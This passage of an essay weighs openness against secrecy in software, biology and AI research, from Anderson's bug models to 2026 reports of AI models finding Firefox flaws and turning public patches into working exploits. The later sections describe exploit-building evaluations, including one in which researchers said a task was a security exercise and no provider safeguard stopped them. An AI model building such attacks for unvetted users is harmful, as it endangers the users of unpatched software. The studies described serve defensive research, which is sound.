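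Gan's figures also depend on the scenario's assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the strength of commercial competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 per cent, the common pace lowers it to 3.8 per cent. Coordination then prevents a catastrophe in about 21 cases out of 100, compared with 69 in the original scenario.

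The choice between a close race and a long lead also depends on how much weight one gives to future generations. Bostrom thought that people who give priority to those now alive have more reason to favour a close race, because it makes the benefits more likely to be widely spread. Advanced AI might create so much wealth that even a tiny share would give a person almost everything they could want, so receiving some share matters far more than receiving a large one. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations has more reason to accept a narrower distribution if it reduces the chance of extinction.

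## Models of when publication helps defenders or attackers

Racing is a danger while developers are still building a technology. Once the technology exists, publication gives it both to people who would misuse it and to people who would protect others. The claim that openness helps defenders holds only if the protectors gain more. In 2002 the computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that with software the two sides can gain equally. Other writers have asked which side gains more from publication about locks, viruses and AI research, and in some cases they favour secrecy.

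### Why the two effects can cancel

Advocates of open source software argue that publishing code helps users find its flaws, and opponents argue that it helps attackers find them too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson accepted both points and worked out their combined effect, starting from reliability growth theory, which describes how programs become more dependable as people test them and remove bugs.

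Testers find the easy bugs first. After a million hours of testing, they have found most of the bugs that take less than a million hours to find on average. If random testing reveals a particular bug at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* hours is e⁻ʳᵗ, so the bug adds an average of *r* × e⁻ʳᵗ to the program's remaining failure rate. In a large program these contributions add up to about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

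The sum takes this form because a well-tested program has about as many bugs that take 1,000 to 10,000 hours to find as bugs that take 10,000 to 100,000. Ten times as much testing removes the bugs in one such range. The easiest bugs left are then ten times harder to find, and the failure rate falls to a tenth.

Now suppose the developer withholds the source code, which makes every bug *λ* times harder to find. In *t* hours, testers find only as many bugs as they would have found in *t*/*λ* hours with the code, so more bugs remain. Someone with the code would find those bugs at a rate of *λK*/*t*. But the attacker doesn't have the code either and works *λ* times more slowly, which brings the rate back to *K*/*t*.

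For example, let *K* be 1 and *λ* be 5. After 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw in the open program. In the closed program, the same testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours, so an attacker with the source code would need about 2,000 hours to find a flaw. Without the source code, the attacker needs five times as long, or about 10,000 hours. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* cites an estimate that *λ* is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

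The result holds only if software has a great many independent bugs, people find them at random, and developers fix them immediately. Openness must also leave the amount of testing and the quality of the code unchanged. Anderson didn't think real software met these conditions. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions of radio spectrum raised very different amounts, but economists use the theorem to identify which conditions to examine.

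### What upsets the balance

Delays in installing fixes help attackers, and help them more when the code is open. Suppose defenders of a closed program take ten months on average to find a certain bug, and attackers take forty. If each side's chance of finding it stays constant from month to month, attackers find it first 20 per cent of the time. If publishing the code makes both sides five times faster, that figure doesn't change. But if users need two months to install a fix, attackers can also succeed by finding the bug soon after the defenders do. Their chance of success is then about 24 per cent with the closed program and 38 per cent with the open one.

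Announcing a flaw can also show attackers where to look. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks began sooner and spread further after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. As Anderson reports the argument, fixing one of many independent flaws hardly makes patched software safer, but announcing it makes unpatched software trivial to attack. On the other hand, companies may fix little unless they expect flaws to be published. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months' notice of a flaw, and the company's departments spent the whole time arguing about which of them was to blame.

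Publication may also change how much work each side does. As long as the risk is small, the monthly chance of a successful attack is roughly *K* times the attackers' hours that month, divided by all the hours of testing so far. If *K* is 1, 10,000 hours of testing and 100 hours of attacks a month give a 1 per cent chance. If publication doubles the attackers' hours, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent if testing triples, but rises to 1.7 per cent if testing grows by only a fifth. Anderson noted that volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them, so a hostile government may pay more attention than they do to a dull component such as a smartcard driver.

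Attackers have a further advantage if a program contains a huge number of obscure bugs, because they need only one. In Anderson's extreme example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding that same bug. If publishing the code made every bug five times easier to find, the attacker would need about 200 hours, and the defender would still miss 99.5 per cent of the bugs after a million hours.

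A program that starts out closed and opens later goes through a dangerous period. After 10,000 hours of closed testing, with *λ* at 5, publication cuts the time an attacker needs from 10,000 hours to 2,000. It takes 8,000 hours of open testing to bring that time back to 10,000. After 100,000 hours of testing following publication, an attacker would need 102,000 hours, compared with 110,000 if the program had stayed closed, so the disadvantage has almost disappeared. The developer can reduce the initial danger by letting friendly reviewers read the code before publication.

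Some departures from the ideal favour openness. For example, programmers may take more care when they know strangers will read their work. If that halves *K*, an attacker needs twice as long, whatever the value of *λ*.

### When secrecy protects

Anderson's model is about people who publish the design of the system they are defending. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton administration, asked why programmers distrust secrecy when soldiers rely on it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 answer, which depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire named the four combinations of these two effects.

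| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft by Swire (2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser may fall in, but the next will walk around it and may tell everyone else where it is. Secrecy works best when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each one, and they don't share what they learn. Mass-market software meets none of these conditions, since an attacker can buy a copy, try thousands of inputs and post the results online. Secrecy works better for a hidden camera, because even repeated attacks may not reveal it.

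By the same reasoning, secrecy should last longer in biology than in software. Someone trying to make a virus can also learn from failure, but each attempt may take months and require scarce skills.

Swire's model also depends on whether defenders can be reached privately. An army knows who its defenders are and can order them to act, so it gains little from publishing. A company whose software is used by millions of people cannot warn all its users without also warning attackers. Vaccine makers are closer to the army's defenders, because a government can speak to a few of them in confidence.

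The model is hard to apply if nobody knows how much attackers have already learned. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack warned that defenders who underestimate attackers' knowledge will make bad decisions, for instance by assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that this knowledge is often hard to estimate. A defender may therefore keep a secret that attackers already share among themselves, or publish one that they would never have found.

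### A software flaw and a dangerous pathogen

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) broke Swire's two effects into more detailed factors. Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to the argument over GPT-2, in which AI researchers on both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Other researchers published similar models immediately, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often made sense for software flaws but might not for AI.

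Their factors come down to four questions:

- **Would attackers have learned it anyway?** They might discover it themselves or hear of it from one another.
- **Can they use it?** Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Ready-made tools bring less skilled people into the zone, and model weights bring in people who can't afford to train a model.
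- **Can defenders act on it?** Knowing how to attack doesn't always help with defence. The blueprint of a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.
- **Is there a cheap fix?** In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single room. The only complete solution was to stop using master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

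A software flaw and a method for making a new virus give nearly opposite answers.

| Question | Software flaw | Method for making a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have learned it anyway? | Often, because flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Less often, if the discovery takes rare expertise |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if someone publishes attack code | Only with laboratory skills and materials |
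| Can defenders act on it? | Usually, with a patch that takes weeks to write | Sometimes, but HIV still has no vaccine |
| Is there a cheap fix? | Yes, automatic updates can deliver it | No, people have to make and distribute a treatment |

The need for laboratory skills is the one answer that makes publishing the virus look safer.

Suppose that publication multiplies the number of capable attackers by *m* and lets defenders prevent a fraction *d* of the harm that each would otherwise do. Publication then reduces total harm only if *m* × (1 − *d*) is less than 1. If eight groups would have found a software flaw anyway, publication brings in two more, and a patch prevents 90 per cent of the damage, the harm falls to about an eighth. If one group would have discovered how to make a virus anyway, publication brings in three more, and the response prevents 20 per cent of the deaths, the harm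 more than triples. With four times as many attackers, defenders would have to prevent more than 75 per cent of the harm for publication to reduce the total.

These figures are invented, and the result might be different for a virus that scientists could quickly develop a treatment for. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that an effective treatment could justify publication. But the comparison shows why good evidence about software does little to address Amodei's worry about biology.

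#### Where AI research falls

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Because AI can imitate people, its misuse often exploits habits that are useful and hard to change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that a software patch can't change.

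Better detection may not solve the problem. Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, was released with a detector for its output. Filtering the articles with this detector left ones that were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many new examples. An attacker could use a public detector to filter articles in the same way. Detecting fake voices might also mean monitoring ordinary telephone calls.

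Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. They thought researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, because small marginal risks add up.

Their framework covers only deliberate misuse. A publication that makes misuse more likely might still be worthwhile for its benefits to science, prosperity or public oversight.

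### One attacker among millions

The defence claim is weakest if a technology lets a few people cause mass harm and no affordable defence exists. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing or global government becomes far stronger than it is today. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

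Bostrom imagined that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need rare materials, and only nine states have such weapons. If anyone could make one at home, many cities would be destroyed by people with a grievance, extortionists or people who just wanted to see what would happen. He thought humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

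A technology can be harder to use and still be a black ball if each use does more damage. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a disease that killed billions, one successful group would be enough to devastate civilization.

The formula for many builders, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the danger from many users if *n* is the number of users. Here *p* is the chance that a given user attempts mass murder, assumed to be one in a million. The last column of the table shows the result if defenders stop 99 per cent of attempts.

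| Users | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

If ten out of 10 million users want to do harm, the rest make no difference unless some of them can stop those ten. Good people can outvote or outspend a bad one, but they can't cure a disease just by being in the majority. This was the weakness in Altman's hope that good people would contain a Dr. Evil.

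Nobody has measured *p*. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. But many of them would lack the skill, patience or materials, so the rate of actual attempts could be far lower. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance of at least one attempt among a billion users is only 63 per cent, and a good defence would probably stop it.

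Bostrom considered it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He also expected that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to ten thousand, halving the attackers helps in only about 7.5 per cent of cases. The same reasoning implies that doubling the number of users adds fairly little risk, while a release that takes a dangerous ability from a thousand people to a hundred million adds much more.

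### Keeping the choice open

Bostrom wrote that people can invent things but cannot "un-invent" them. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer who withholds a technology can still publish it later. Developers therefore have a reason to wait even when publication looks beneficial on balance.

Suppose a release has a 90 per cent chance of doing 5 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 30 units of harm. Publishing it now is worth 1.5 units on average (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30). If a year of testing would reveal whether the release is harmful, and the delay would reduce the good from 5 units to 4, the developer can wait and publish only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 3.6 units on average (0.9 × 4).

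Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something and acts on it. If the year of testing revealed nothing and the developer published anyway, the expected value would fall to 0.6. Some publications also have longer-lasting effects than others. A published software flaw becomes mostly harmless once people install the patch, but a recipe for an incurable disease stays dangerous until somebody finds a cure.

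Because nobody can reverse a publication, a single mistaken laboratory can decide for everyone. If twenty laboratories hold the same dangerous result and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 64 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if all twenty mean well and share the same goals.

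### What secrecy costs and how long it lasts

Delay can do more harm than it prevents. In the example above, publishing immediately is better if waiting a year loses more than about 3.3 of the 5 units of good. Some losses are also irreversible, since a patient who dies while a treatment is secret can't benefit from its later release. A company that keeps a decisive technology to itself might become too powerful for anyone to make it share.

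Secrets are also hard to keep, as Bostrom's own story shows. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish related work. In Bostrom's imaginary world, where nuclear bombs are easy to make, Szilard would have to explain the danger to persuade them, which would spread the secret. If the government closed physics departments, the dismissed students would try to guess why. Even perfect secrecy would fail once somebody abroad made the same discovery. In reality, spies helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, but Bostrom thought it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

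Bostrom therefore regarded censorship as at best a stopgap. His more general solution was surveillance good enough to catch anyone preparing an attack, combined with a global authority that could make every country cooperate. He imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. At $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledged that such a system could entrench a tyranny and did not settle whether it would be worth the risk. People who support openness because they fear concentrated power might consider this solution worse than the technology it is meant to control.

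Even a temporary secret is useful if people use the time to develop protection, such as better disease monitoring or air filters. Bostrom calls this strategy of slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones "differential technological development." If no protection is possible, secrecy only postpones the disaster, though publication would still bring it sooner.

The best argument for publication in a dangerous field is that defenders cannot prepare for threats they don't know about. Vaccine researchers who don't know that a virus can become more contagious may work on the wrong problem. Sometimes defenders need only a warning, and sometimes they need the full method to test a treatment. A warning adds little if the danger is already obvious.

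Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers can publish a general result and withhold the details, code or trained model, or share these only with selected scientists. They can also release defensive tools first. Restricting access works best when the useful defenders are few and easy to identify, as in Swire's military case. It works badly when an unknown outsider is most likely to find the solution. It also requires somebody to choose who gets access. Howard Morland, who wrote a 1979 article in *The Progressive* on the secrets of the hydrogen bomb, argued that letting a few designated experts put subjects off limits had helped the nuclear establishment carry on without challenge.

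## The security record of open source software

Anderson's balance between attackers and defenders holds only under ideal conditions, so the argument depends on what happens to real programs. Cascio and other early advocates of an open singularity thought the record of open source software already supported their case. Researchers who tested that belief found much weaker support. In 2026 AI found hundreds of flaws that human readers had overlooked, but it also made published fixes easier to turn into attacks.

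### Linus's law

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Raymond argued that if enough people use and read a program, somebody will soon notice almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it.

Publishing source code improves security only if people examine the code, some of them are skilled enough to recognise a flaw, and a fix reaches users before attackers exploit it. Publication allows outsiders to look, but it guarantees none of these things.

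Ordinary bugs are easy to notice because they disrupt users, for example by crashing the program. A security flaw may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it, so people tend to find it only if they search for it, and few people know how. If an ordinary programmer who reads a file has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing a subtle flaw, and a specialist has a 20 per cent chance, it would take about 220 ordinary readers to match one specialist.

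### Comparisons of open and closed programs

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared the published security flaws of 17 widely used open and closed source programs, including browsers, web servers, operating systems and databases. He found no significant difference between the two groups in how severe the flaws were, how disclosures developed over time or how makers patched flaws. Patching depended more on each maker's policy than on whether its code was public.

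Coverity, a company that sold tools for finding bugs automatically, reported 0.59 defects per thousand lines of open source code in 2013, against 0.72 in proprietary code. A year earlier the two figures had been almost equal. These counts include only the kinds of mistake the tool recognises, and Coverity's tool had missed Heartbleed, one of the most serious flaws of the decade.

Openness seems to make a clearer difference to speed. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that open source makers released fixes sooner than closed source makers. But Ransbotham (2010) found, in two years of alerts from companies' intrusion detection systems, that attackers also exploited flaws in open source programs sooner and more widely. Together, the results suggest that public code speeds up both defenders and attackers, as Anderson's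 model assumes.

All these comparisons are weakened by their reliance on counts of known flaws, which depend on how hard people searched as well as how many flaws there were. Popular programs attract more searchers, and companies can fix flaws in closed code without telling anyone. Programs also differ in age, size and purpose, and researchers can't randomly assign them to be open or closed.

#### More reviewers and more flaws

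Studies within a single project avoid some of these problems. *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) examined the core of a commercial version of Linux. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw as files changed by fewer. Meneely and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 flaws in Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to have flaws, even after the researchers allowed for file size.

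This doesn't mean that reviewers create flaws, since difficult and important files probably have both more people working on them and more mistakes. But if having more people were enough to make code secure, one would expect at least some sign of it. The Chromium study did find a benefit from experience, as files were less likely to have flaws if their reviewers had previously helped fix security problems.

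Scrutiny also works slowly. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a flaw in a large open source project survives about four years on average. The figure was about two years for Chromium, which Google pays engineers to maintain, and about seven for OpenSSL, which had very little money for most of its history. Both projects publish their code, so openness can't explain the difference.

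The best evidence that long scrutiny makes software more secure comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for careful audits. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied seven and a half years of its history and found that people reported fewer and fewer flaws in the oldest code. Even so, 62 per cent of the flaws reported in those years were already in the code when that period began.

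### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a mistake that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or secret keys. The mistake, later called Heartbleed, stayed in the public source code for two years. A Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently, and the project announced it in April 2014.

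Many of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, but only one person worked on it full time, and donations came to about $2,000 a year. Each company could assume somebody else was checking the code. After the Heartbleed bug became public, companies including Google and Microsoft pledged millions of dollars for neglected open source projects, which suggests they had come to see the problem as a lack of money and labour.

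Microsoft repaired a flaw in November 2014 that had been in Windows for 19 years, so Heartbleed doesn't show that closed code would have been safer. Because OpenSSL's code was public, two outside groups that lost confidence in it could start their own versions. Repairs still reached some users slowly. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found no sign of attacks before the announcement in the traffic it examined, but attacks began within a day of it, and almost two months later about 3 per cent of the most popular encrypted sites remained vulnerable.

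The attack on xz, a compression program in most versions of Linux, exploited the project's openness to contributors. One unpaid volunteer maintained xz. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements, while other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained that the maintainer was too slow. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a backdoor, a secret way into computers that ran it.

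Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor five weeks later because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. The main stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the new release. Freund could trace the delay to its cause partly because he could inspect the code, and others could quickly confirm what he found. But someone doing an ordinary review of the public code would probably have missed the backdoor, since Jia Tan had disguised part of it as test data and included another part only in the finished package.

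Closed companies are vulnerable to infiltration too. In 2020 intruders put a backdoor into a closed product from SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded it, and it went unnoticed for most of the year. The xz case ended better, though largely by luck. The xz case weakens the participation claim more than the scrutiny claim, because a project that welcomes strangers needs some way to distinguish well-meaning contributors from patient spies.

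### AI finds what readers missed

Mozilla's Firefox browser is a demanding test for a new way of finding flaws, because its code has been public for more than twenty years and Mozilla pays outsiders who report security problems. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code. The model reported its first serious flaw after twenty minutes. Over two weeks, it scanned nearly 6,000 files and found 22 security flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

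Mozilla then built its own search system and later ran it with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released to the public. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives an average of 21.5 a month for 2025. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at roughly 420. That total does not appear in Mozilla's account, but it is consistent with the company's graph, which shows 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026.

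Of the 423 April bugs, Mythos Preview found 271 that were fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of these highly severe. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by other means. AI therefore accounted for about 345 of the bugs. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. An attacker usually needs more than one bug, because Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted area with little access to the rest of the computer.

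So hundreds of serious flaws had remained despite public code, paid bug reports and two decades of human attention. Firefox was probably becoming safer in April, although the number of published flaws would suggest it had become twenty times worse. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) warned against such counts because software makers don't have to list the flaws they find themselves.

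Openness helped at first because Anthropic's researchers could search the code as outsiders. Mozilla later did most of the work internally with a closed model, and a company with closed code can search its own programs the same way. In *Microsoft's Patching* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier noted that Microsoft fixed 570 flaws in July, 620 in August and about 972 in September, each a record. AI therefore gives closed software some of the scrutiny that advocates of openness expected only from open code. But if the owner of closed code neglects the search or hides the results, outsiders still can't read the code themselves.

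Finding flaws also creates work. Mozilla recalls that only months earlier, most AI-written reports to open source projects were plausible but wrong, and wasted maintainers' time. The April reports were good, but more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A project with one volunteer, like xz, could receive equally good reports and be unable to fix the flaws.

Nobody knows how many flaws remain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 highly severe ones in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). If the number is limited, defenders can eventually find them all. If it is close to Anderson's extreme case of a million obscure bugs, attackers will keep finding ones that defenders missed. Schneier expects discoveries to rise as models improve and then fall as flaws run out, but doesn't predict when.

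### Project Glasswing

In March, AI was much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks. It succeeded with only two flaws, on a system without some of the browser's normal protections, and the tests cost about $4,000. Ben Asher and colleagues thought this gap gave defenders an advantage but doubted that it would last.

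Anthropic's Mythos Preview could combine flaws into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the main reasons the model was not released generally. Instead, Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April, which gives selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, and offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers.

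The aim is to let defenders repair important software before attackers have equally good tools. According to the research group Epoch AI (2026), notable organisations published about 1,550 high-severity and critical flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. Mozilla's experience also suggests that defenders can benefit greatly from a powerful model whose weights stay private.

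Glasswing resembles the case Swire called information sharing, where a secret would help both attackers and defenders, so its holder gives it only to known defenders. That works well for a browser with a paid security team, but less well for thousands of small projects whose volunteers a company may never think to invite. Anthropic and OpenAI also decide who counts as a defender, a kind of private control that advocates of openness distrust.

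The advantage is temporary as well. In August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the weights of GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places the model's cybersecurity ability where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. After Z.ai released a cheaper version, the developer jyn wrote in September that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time. In jyn's view, AI could find and fix the flaws quickly enough, but getting the fixes onto people's computers was the hard part.

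### From a published fix to an attack

The patch gap is the time between when a security fix is published and when users install it. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, and open source projects often put the fix in their public code before users can install it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open source projects and found that attackers who watched the code could often get a head start of weeks or months.

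Few attackers had the skill to turn a published fix into an attack. In 2020 the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI removes this obstacle. Anthropic turned off its safeguards and gave its models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs on web pages, and 21 fixes for the core of Windows. For each fix, the model had to crash the unrepaired software using the flaw that the fix addressed, then turn the crash into a working attack.

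| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Source code available to the model | Yes | No |
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to its first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Flaws for which it built a working attack | 8 | 8 |
| Flaws for which Claude Opus 4.8 did so | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview built its eight Firefox attacks in about 12 hours. The corresponding fixes were public for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. With a gap of that length, and if everyone installs updates on the day they come out, an attacker who needs a month after a fix is published is too late, but one who needs two days has 17 days to attack. Releasing every fix within a week of publication would reduce that period to at most five days.

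The Firefox test was easier than a real attack, because the models worked on the JavaScript engine alone and didn't have to escape the browser's sandbox. Real attackers must also find victims and avoid detection. But work that once needed scarce experts had become much faster.

#### What hidden source code still protects

The Windows test is the best available evidence on whether keeping source code secret stops AI from studying a fix. The models had only the finished programs from before and after each fix, a rough reconstruction of the code, function names and Microsoft's public description of each flaw. Mythos Preview still built attacks for 38 per cent of the Windows flaws, compared with 44 per cent of the Firefox flaws. The Windows attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

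These percentages can't precisely measure the value of secrecy, because the programs, kinds of flaw and tasks all differed. Opus 4.8 completed no Windows attacks, which suggests that hidden code still makes attacks harder. But a delay of a few hours hardly matters if users install fixes days later. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, usually takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of devices.

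Closed software's more useful advantage is timing. Microsoft can keep a repair private until the day it ships, so attackers and users receive it together, whereas Firefox's fixes were visible for weeks before release. An open source project can do the same by holding back the fix without hiding the rest of its code. The experiment also began with known repairs, so it doesn't show how much secrecy hinders a search for flaws that nobody has found yet.

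#### An open-weight model and six Firefox releases

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, tested whether an attacker could get similar results from an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. The researchers gave the model each Firefox version, simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. The model had up to 48 hours to produce a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer even if the visitor clicked nothing.

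It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox's faster updates, already close to weekly, had not closed the gap. The researchers told the model that the task was a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment, so a beginner couldn't expect to repeat the result for $1,000. The six successes were also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same second flaw, which Mozilla didn't know about. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reported that the model found this flaw again in every attempt. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October,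 which should make similar attacks harder.

The same method failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on the attempt. Most of Chrome's code is public too, so openness alone didn't decide the result. Ament and colleagues don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, and they make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

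The study does show that finding flaws quickly has a drawback, because every fix gives attackers a new clue until users install it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some fixes for flaws that stronger models found first. A closed model's discoveries can therefore help people who have only an open one.

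### How projects are changing disclosure

Open source projects often handle serious flaws under an embargo, in which a few maintainers prepare the fix privately and announce it once it is ready. AI makes it dangerous to leak even a few details before then. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), Schneier quotes a maintainer of the programming language OCaml who knew only roughly what a flaw was about when his own AI agents found it. In the same case, according to KIberblick, somebody scanned the maintainer's proposed fix ten minutes after it became public.

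Mozilla has halved its main release cycle and now issues updates every week, as Chrome does. It has gone back to keeping some tests private until the fix ships, because a test for a flaw can reveal how to trigger it. It also restricts access to bug reports until most users have updated.

Mozilla next plans to stagger its repairs, but has not said when it will begin. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the part of Firefox that displays a page and another to escape the sandbox. If Mozilla publishes fixes for the two kinds at different times, each fix reveals only half of an attack. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of exploiting any published fix and a 5 per cent chance of finding a suitable unpublished flaw, staggering would cut the chance of a complete attack from 25 to 2.5 per cent. But GLM-5.3 repeatedly found the unpublished flaw needed to complete an attack, so the plan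 will work well only if such flaws become rare.

Ament and colleagues also advise projects to keep fixes private until they can ship them, but fewer people check a private fix. Li and Paxson found that 7 per cent of security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely and nearly 5 per cent damaged the software in some way. Some makers also find it harder than others to deliver fixes quickly. A browser can update itself within days, but new software for routers and phones often takes weeks or months to reach users.

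At least one company has gone further and closed its code. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, had been open source for five years. Bailey Pumfleet announced the change in April in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (2026), giving AI-driven attacks as the only reason. A separate version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, remains open.

The Linux news site It's FOSS objected that Cal.com treated AI only as a tool for attackers, although defenders can use it too. It also pointed out that the company had already rewritten important parts of its service, such as the login system, without updating the public code. Outsiders who studied the public version were therefore no longer checking the code that customers used.

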